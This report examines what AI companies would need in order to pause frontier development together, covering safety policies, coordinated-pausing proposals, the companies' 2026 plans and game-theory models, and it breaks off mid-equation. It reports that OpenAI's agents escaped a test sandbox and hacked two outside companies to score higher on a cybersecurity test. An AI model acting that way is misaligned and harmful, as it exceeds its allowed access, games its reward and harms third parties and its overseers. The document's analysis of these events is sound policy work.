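# What AI companies would need in order to pause together: shared standards, verification and government support

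## Why companies say they cannot pause safely alone

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards, a difficulty most of its rivals also report. As an example, it said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models that September, which weakened its competitive position somewhat, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for standards common to all leading developers. These would let a company be careful without falling behind its competitors, according to the summary in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

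Companies that say they cannot pause safely alone are making two claims, which are often confused. The first is that a company that stops while its rivals continue can lose customers, staff, investment and its technical lead. The second is about safety. If the danger comes from the most capable models, whoever builds them, a company that stops building them removes only one source of danger and may let a less careful developer take the lead. Commercial losses give the company a reason not to stop, but only the safety risk gives the public a reason to object to it stopping alone.

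Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are behind them, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Chinese models as closing the gap. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is his own estimate, and as a competitor he has an interest in sounding unable to stop.

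### From pretraining to release

A company that says "we have paused" can mean several things, because a model is developed in stages and the company can stop at any of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes these stages in simplified form in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

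In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pachocki argues that better prediction brings abilities nobody designed or foresaw. Researchers at OpenAI did not know in advance that a given level of prediction would produce fluent conversation or, later, new results in mathematics. Halting pretraining therefore stops the main source of these unforeseen abilities, and it also idles the most expensive part of the process.

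A company that pauses its largest training runs can continue other work, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would recover part of the lost time, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month. A member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If so, a company that halts only its largest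 runs can use small experiments to find better methods during the pause, which will make its next large run stronger.

Later training covers finetuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it rewards successful attempts at a task. This stage can raise capability a great deal without any new pretraining. Training models to reason step by step did so, and Pachocki concedes that the pretraining measure he favours does not capture the gain. A company could therefore keep a promise to halt pretraining and still end the pause with a much more capable system. Halting later training as well would prevent those gains, but clever prompting will still get more out of the pretrained model.

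The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff have a model write code, run experiments and take tests before outsiders see it. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Axios reports that the following month, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Halting releases would not have prevented this. Company rules also cover less at this stage. The risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models deployed externally, but they apply to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

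Release is the stage customers notice. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it and costs the developer revenue, but the company can continue every earlier stage and extend its private lead while the public sees nothing new. Even careful readers can lose track of which stage a company has stopped. The Business Times, for example, first says Anthropic delayed a model's release, and only later in the article says it delayed the model's pretraining.

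### Pausing and pacing

A pause temporarily halts one or more of these activities. Most company leaders say they instead want what they call pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work keeps up, without necessarily halting anything. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired her, coined the term, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with two dismissed colleagues (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman described pacing more loosely, saying that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

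The distinction between pausing and pacing is less clear than the words suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he includes the delay to pretraining among the voluntary steps he sets out. He is rejecting a halt to AI development as a whole, whereas Anthropic paused one stage for some weeks as a means of pacing. In his September essay, he had ranked a full "pause" as the hardest to reach of several possible international agreements.

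A company that pauses alone sets its own terms and can drop them when it likes. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments without a permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In a joint pause, several developers stop on the same terms. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of coordinating one with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui doubted that the competitors would agree. A legally required pause binds companies whether they agree or not. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training, internal use or release where the risk is unacceptable. He argues that a single company ignoring voluntary rules could endanger everyone. However, a national law applies only within that country.

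### From the 2023 letter to recursive self-improvement

The idea of a joint pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company within months, and two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, argued publicly that a six-month pause was a bad idea.

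The institute later went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people endorsed the ban, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying that year's models for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since they could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but a weaker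 one against the 2023 proposal as a whole. Amodei also lists public deliberation among the uses of extra time, and legislators could have started that with the models available in 2023.

Company leaders say they changed their minds mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It ranges from engineers using AI as an assistant to what Pachocki calls full recursive self-improvement, an entirely automated process with no human oversight, which nobody claims to have reached. Laboratories worry that the shift from one to the other will speed up progress faster than people can learn to understand and monitor the results. In an earlier statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had already asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared that point. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything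 is not the future we want* reports that the company now expects AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress.

The two companies' leaders differ on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, primarily because of its growing ability to build its successors. In November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a steep acceleration in the company's pretraining results in 2026, but he attributed most of it to long-term research and investment in computing and only a smaller part to automation. Both accounts could be true, since they cover different companies and different measures. Pachocki also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Still,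 his explanation of the gains so far, made with access to OpenAI's internal figures, is a reason for caution about the urgency in Amodei's account.

Many employees shared the executives' worry. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatures, and Mowshowitz's later *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, arguing that no single company or country can slow it down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*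 points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

### What a joint pause would need

Suppose two developers each promise to stop before their models become dangerous. The first runs its tests, finds the results alarming and stops. The second runs different tests, sees nothing alarming and continues. Both have acted honestly, but the more cautious company loses ground to its competitor. To prevent this, developers need a shared standard that sets a capability threshold, how to measure it and the safeguards required before anyone passes it. The standard must also specify how the pause ends. Pachocki asks for both a first limit on development and a concrete statement of what developers must achieve before crossing it.

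Even if companies agree on a threshold, one of them could cheat. Training runs take place in private data centres, and internal use may leave no trace outside the company. A developer that suspects another of cheating has a reason to cheat too, so even a false suspicion can break the agreement. Companies therefore need verification, a way for outsiders to establish that each company has really stopped. Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators in each company with access close to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. At least one market-leading company has made verification an explicit condition. Lawfare quotes it as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

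Government support is meant to deal with two remaining problems. First, some developers will not sign, and only governments can compel those at home or negotiate over those abroad. Second, the companies that do sign may be breaking competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), because authorities scrutinize rivals that agree to restrict what they make. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny alone may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial.

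Companies disagree about how much government support they need before they can coordinate. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support. Altman says OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". These positions are compatible if agreeing how to measure danger is legally safer than agreeing to stop work.

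### Those who reject the premise

Some people doubt that there is a problem for a joint pause to solve, partly because they think talk of AI escaping control overstates the danger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a critic quoted by Common Dreams complained that words such as "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, because the developer had told the models to score well on a hacking test and they did what the scoring encouraged. This seems a fair correction to the headlines, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because a badly specified reward still led to real intrusions at companies that had nothing to do with the test. The sceptics have a stronger case about scale. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, and his fear that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months is a forecast.

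Others think a pause would do harm. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that delay would deprive people of medical and economic benefits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a joint pause because a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everybody under an antitrust waiver. He expects this to concentrate power further. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute accepts that a slowdown is possible in theory but calls the coordination it would need "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

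The most direct objection to the companies' case is that they could stop now. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, declined to praise OpenAI for disclosing its agents' attack and said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made a milder version of the point. In September he called for voluntary slowdowns until shared standards exist, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

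Amodei replies that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices through recruitment and reputation, and that this influence weakens if the company falls behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a company racing to stay in front pushes its rivals to race too, and that Amodei admits the influence still works to some extent from second place. That admission weakens the case for holding the lead no matter what. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's September halt also show that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for anyone. But Anthropic has so far committed to a delay of at least six weeks at one stage, and Amodei thinks the research needs a year or two.

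## What company policies and proposals say

Anthropic removed from its written policy a promise to pause if it thought its models were unsafe. Nine months later, it delayed its next pretraining run. A safety policy is therefore poor evidence of what a company will do, but it shows what outsiders can hold the company to. A joint pause would probably build on these policies, since they already contain capability thresholds and required safeguards, and most contain some condition for stopping.

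### Five companies' safety policies

In a frontier safety policy, a developer sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do when a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows five of these policies as they stood that month. (xAI is now SpaceXAI, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.)

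| Company | Risks covered | What crossing a threshold requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Stronger security and release safeguards; a halt if they are insufficient |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
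| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Mitigation, with conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | A halt to development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Conditions for halting release, but none for halting development |

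The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover AI that does AI research. Meta's does not, and the nearest category in xAI's is loss of control. This gap matters because recursive self-improvement is the main reason company leaders now give for slowing down. If the five companies had agreed in December 2025 to stop at the thresholds in their own policies, automating its AI research would not by itself have required Meta to stop.

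Companies that name the same danger measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the model's help with a baseline that excludes generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a model. Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. Under a literal reading, Meta need not stop if a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same help, because Meta's model would no longer provide it uniquely.

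OpenAI sorts capabilities by whether they could lead to severe harm, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fell far short of this very high threshold, but the threshold concerns what a model could do as well as what it has done.

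Policies usually require a developer to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and to stop only if those safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI must secure a model it rates High during development and add protections before releasing it. A Critical model, one that opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, needs sufficient safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". Meta makes the clearest promise of the five companies, saying that if it cannot mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development". xAI commits to very little, listing numerical thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

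At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who apply these rules work for the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee can delay a release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, is also a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, but they still define their own thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for the Californian law separate from its main policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can submit one text to satisfy the law and work from another.

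### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if the wider risk landscape changes, for example because another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to AiNews, OpenAI would have to confirm that the landscape had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

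The comparison with the industry norm limits OpenAI less than it appears to. The norm falls when one developer cuts its safeguards, and OpenAI could then lower its own while staying just above the norm. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but a company that believes the danger already exists elsewhere can always argue that it adds little.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and removed a promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic reasons that withholding its own models would not make the world much safer if other companies are releasing dangerous ones. It will still hold itself to the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

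The exception makes some sense because a company far ahead of everyone else loses less by stopping, and nobody else is about to build the same thing. But the exception will seldom apply if the few months' lead that Amodei describes does not count as substantial.

Kaplan gave Transformer two reasons for the change. Anthropic had made its commitments alone, hoping they would lead to legislation or a treaty, and neither had come. He also argued that a company must train frontier models if it is to study their risks and be believed when it talks about them. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of this type of policy, gave a less familiar reason. He said the old commitments pressured staff to understate a model's capabilities in internal risk assessments, because a finding of high capability would trigger obligations the company could hardly meet.

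Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, accepts that the reasoning is internally consistent but finds the change unsettling. Anthropic says it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, but he thinks "will not" would be more accurate. In his view, voluntary pledges were meant to build political support for binding rules, and the company most committed to safety has now admitted that it cannot be relied on to keep its pledges. Hashim and Kaplan both think that promises by individual companies have failed to bring about rules for all of them.

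Karnofsky's point is the bigger problem for a joint pause. If staff at a single company felt pressure to find that their model was below the threshold, they would feel far more pressure when a result above it could stop the whole industry.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes a scheme for AI companies to pause together. Unlike that year's open letter, it asks companies to stop only if a model fails a test.

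The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and finetuning it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and stops publishing related research.
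3. Other developers learn of the result and stop the same activities.
4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and prepares controls on its use.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause. Otherwise a developer could adjust a model until it barely passed and then resume development. They also want participants not to release the weights of frontier models publicly, because nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded.

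Meanwhile, the other developers must wait for a competitor to repair its model, even though their own have not failed any tests. Alaga and Schuett expect them to want to restart sooner than the company with the problem, so it matters a good deal who gives permission.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results, and only public pressure and whistleblowers push them to comply. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract, monitor one another, pay penalties for breaking it and take disputes to an independent arbitrator. With a mutual auditor, every developer hires the same outside body, which runs the tests, notifies the others of a failure and decides when work may resume. Under pausing requirements, the law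 requires developers to commission tests and to pause if a model fails, and a regulator fines those who don't comply and decides when they may restart.

Alaga and Schuett see the voluntary version as a stopgap, because a single developer outside it might cause severe harm. A contract is more binding, but courts in many countries cannot easily make a company do what it promised, so a rich developer might pay the penalty and keep training. Penalties tied to revenue would make that more expensive. Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor best balances what would be good for society with what companies might accept, and they want legal requirements eventually. An auditor may also reduce the difficulty with competition law, because rivals would not have to talk to each other directly.

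A mutual auditor would partly address Karnofsky's concern. Its staff would have less reason than a developer's employees to underrate a model, though the developers would still be its customers. Developers would also still have a reason to train models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett hope to limit this by keeping test data private.

Alaga and Schuett do not propose a danger threshold for their scheme, and they leave open what makes two models "similar" or a piece of research "related". Similarity could depend on size, design, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let rivals continue with models that differ on paper but are just as dangerous, while under a broad one a single failure would halt development at every frontier laboratory.

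A company could also misuse the scheme by triggering a pause dishonestly, either to hold competitors back if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind. To stop developers from using small experiments to prepare a jump in capability, a pause would have to restrict research as well as large training runs. But some safety techniques also make models more capable, so the restriction might block the safety research that the pause is meant to make time for. Alaga and Schuett suggest letting safety research continue with limited data and computing power.

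They acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits, but cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not mention pausing because a competitor had detected dangerous capabilities, which is the step that requires coordination.

### Anthropic's offers in 2026

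In June 2026, four months after dropping its own pledge, Anthropic made a conditional pledge in an essay called *When AI builds itself*. It would slow down only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That prediction may be right, but the same objection would apply to any joint pause, since each company's promise depends on the others keeping theirs. The offer still needs a way to start, because if every developer made it and then waited for someone else to move, they could all keep their word without slowing down.

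Anthropic was also asking for legislation by then. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring developers to test their models, publish summaries and regular risk reports, and engage at least one independent evaluator. The public would then know more about a dangerous model.

Amodei went further in September and proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. None of the steps set a point at which anyone had to stop. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. He wrote that it was easy to say one favoured pacing but much harder to defend any particular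 mechanism.

Twelve days later Amodei offered some mechanisms, in what he called an early outline for legislation based on five principles.

The first principle is risk assessment. A developer would have to assess a frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. It would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without publishing it, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The second is testing by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The testers would also check how well the company protects its model weights and technical secrets. The third is embedded evaluators.

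Under the fourth principle, a developer that had just trained a frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build a more capable successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running out of control. Under the fifth principle, regulators could block a model if it passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

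During the wait, a developer could go on using its previous model for AI-driven research, so the rule would keep that research about one model behind for two or three months, not halt it. Whether this is long depends on how quickly new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training finished, but at that pace a 60-day wait would be a real constraint.

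Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose. A short wait is roughly what one would expect from a company whose rivals have no such rule, but it means the trial will provide little evidence of how a 90-day wait would affect a company.

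The trial exempts alignment, security and other safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. Alaga and Schuett ran into the same difficulty three years earlier, and Amodei's rule does not remove it.

Most critics of the legislative plan focus on who would do the judging. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An opinion piece in Hot Air alleges that the outside auditors would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece assumes bad faith throughout, but any such law would need strict rules on evaluators' independence, whatever Amodei's motives.

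Mowshowitz supports the proposals but fears they will be too weak. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and he notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release. His main concern is what happens after a bad result. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block the model, and complying with the law would not shield a company from liability for harm it caused. Some members of Congress think even this is insufficient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, though it describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

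### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. The first of its two principles would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI would raise the limit as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

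Unlike anything in the other schemes, the relative limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. OpenAI's reason is that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the constraints in the near term, and says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. One is how to compare a model's intelligence with a person's, since models already exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a partial measure of capability, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4*.

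The principle about safeguards is closer to coordinated pausing, but it reverses the burden of proof. Alaga and Schuett would let work continue unless a test finds something dangerous. OpenAI would have work stop at the threshold unless the developer can show that its safeguards are good enough. This makes a large difference if the tests are poor, because under coordinated pausing everyone can continue when a danger goes undetected.

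How strict shared standards would be depends on who assesses the evidence. OpenAI says the standards must accommodate different technical approaches and will inevitably require some judgment. This seems reasonable, but two honest developers could then judge differently, and the more cautious one could still fall behind. In an earlier statement, OpenAI wanted the frontier laboratories to agree on shared safety principles, but in September 2026 it asked governments to establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

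OpenAI's Charter, a much older document, takes a different approach to the race. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor deserved its help, and the result would be a single leading project, which fits badly with OpenAI's November statement rejecting "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

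### The proposals compared

The table shows what each scheme would stop and who would decide to stop it. It omits Amodei's three September steps because they do not halt any activity by themselves. A dash marks a term that published accounts do not specify.

| Scheme | Trigger | Activity stopped | Condition for resuming | Judge | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary | A model fails danger tests | Training and release of that model and similar ones; publication of related research | Safety threshold reached | Each developer | Public pressure |
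| Coordinated pausing, by contract | Same | Same | Same | Developers together | Contractual penalties |
| Coordinated pausing, mutual auditor | Same | Same | Same | Shared auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
| Coordinated pausing, by law | Same | Same | Same | Regulator, advised by auditor | Fines |
| Anthropic's June offer | Every rival slows down | Anthropic's own progress slows | — | — | — |
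| Amodei's blocking power | A model passes a threshold without matching safeguards | Training, internal use or release | Safeguards match the capability | Regulator | Government blocks the model |
| Amodei's waiting period | Developer trains a new frontier model | Using it to build a more capable successor | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends them | Agency | — |
| Anthropic's trial | Same | Same, with safety work exempt | 14 days pass | Anthropic | None |
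| OpenAI's relative limit | AI reaches the current limit relative to people | Further gains in intelligence | Safety techniques and human capabilities improve | — | — |
| OpenAI's safeguards rule | A model reaches the next threshold | Further gains in capability | Developer shows sufficient safeguards | — | — |

Filling in the dashes would still leave the thresholds without values. A regulator with the power to block models needs to know which ones to block, and neither Alaga and Schuett's most demanding version nor OpenAI's principles specify this. The companies' own policies contain thresholds, but these cover different risks and use different baselines, so developers could not simply adopt them as a common standard.

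The schemes also end a pause in one of two ways. Some allow work to resume only after a safety threshold is met or safeguards are demonstrated. These pauses have no maximum length, so developers who agree to one may have to stop for years. Other schemes set a waiting period, which is easier to accept because it ends on a known date. Unless the agency steps in, however, work can resume then even if no one has learned enough about the model.

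Of the companies' legislative plans, Amodei's goes furthest, but he still thinks a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. He worries about authoritarian states and lost benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. A verified pause that included China would largely address the first of these reasons but not the other two, so better coordination alone might not persuade him.

Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. He also complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if it could not. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he sets no threshold and names no outside judge. The promise closely resembles the one Anthropic removed from its written policy in February.

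## What game theory and experiments predict

Whether companies would keep a bargain like the one Anthropic offered in June depends on what each gains by breaking it, how soon the others find out and what they can do about it. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives exact conditions under which they would keep it. Nobody has measured the payoffs to real companies, so those in the following example are illustrative.

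### A single decision

Two equally matched companies each decide whether to pause or continue training, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one company, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Company continues | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. The company therefore does better by continuing whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Axios described the laboratories' position as this kind of prisoner's dilemma in July 2026. Promises make no difference, because a company that trusts its rival to keep a promise still gains 2 by breaking its own.

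The payoff of 5 for continuing alone reflects an assumption that winning alone is worth a lot. If the winner would instead have to rush out a system that might ruin everyone, including the winner, continuing alone might be worth only 2. A joint pause is then the best result for both companies, and neither wants to break it. But a company that expects its rival to continue should still continue, since continuing is then worth 1 and pausing is worth 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the company should pause only if it thinks p is above one half.

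Some company leaders talk as though they are in an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) says the exchange suggests that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. These statements are weak evidence, because a company that planned to defect would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to slow down.

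In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same two firms can face either game. When the risk is low relative to the profit from a better model, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If that is right, a joint pause becomes easier to keep as models become more dangerous, provided the companies agree on how dangerous the models are.

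The same disagreement appears in writing on competition between countries. The title of one essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, rejects the usual description. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, with some stated uncertainty, that a country's incentives favour racing only if its opponent also races. A country that starts racing may also convince its opponent, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible.

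Whether countries prefer a moratorium to racing depends heavily on how much they would lose by coming second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 for a moratorium. In a simplified case with two evenly matched countries, a country that races while the other pauses is certain to win, unless a disaster, which has a 15% chance, leaves everyone with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 and a joint moratorium is worth 1 − W/2, so both countries prefer the moratorium if W is below 0.3. Someone who thinks the winner takes nearly everything will therefore reject a moratorium that someone with a low enough estimate of W would accept, even if they agree about the danger.

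### Repeated decisions

Two companies decide month after month whether to stay paused, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. Under a strategy economists call a grim trigger, each stays paused as long as the other does, but races forever once it discovers a defection.

Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next period's payoff compared with this period's. Let k be the number of periods before the other company detects a defection. A company that keeps the pause gets R in every period, which is worth

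R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A company that defects gets T for k periods and then P for ever, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d).

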